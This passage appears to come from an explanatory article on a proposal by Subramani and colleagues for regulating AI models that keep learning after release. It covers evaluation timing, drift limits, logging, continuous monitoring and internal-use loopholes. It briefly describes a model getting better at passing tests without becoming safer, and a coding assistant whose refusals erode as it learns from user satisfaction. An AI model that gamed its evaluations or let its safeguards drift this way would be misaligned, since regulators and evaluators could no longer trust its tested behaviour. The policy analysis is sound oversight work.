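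Evaluations would also be difficult to time. If an evaluation takes two weeks and a company releases a version every five hours, users will be about 67 versions past the one tested when the results arrive. The company could hold back updates until the evaluation was finished, but it would lose much of the benefit of learning quickly. It could also run shorter tests on every version, but if the model then learned from those tests, it might get better at passing them without becoming any safer.

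The group proposes other measures to accompany a limit on distance. Developers could keep detailed logs of what a model learned after release, to help investigators find out when a fault appeared. Developers could also separate the parts of a model responsible for safety from the parts that learn, although this would have the same weakness as parameter isolation. Regulators could monitor models continuously instead of approving them once. The group acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

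One of its examples shows why a general rule against declining skills wouldn't be enough. Users sometimes object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate purpose, such as testing their own company's security. If the assistant learns from their satisfaction, it will gradually refuse less often. Its coding scores could stay the same or improve, and its customers might be happier. Regression tests would catch this only if they covered refusals, and evaluators would have to decide which refusals were worth keeping.

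Companies' behavior would also depend on when a rule applies. If only public release triggered an evaluation, a company could avoid the delay by keeping its fastest-learning model for internal research. In their scenario of mostly internal use, Subramani and colleagues assume that regulators put little pressure on companies to avoid a large gap between internal and public models. A drift limit that covered internal use would close this loophole, but regulators would need access to models that companies had never released.
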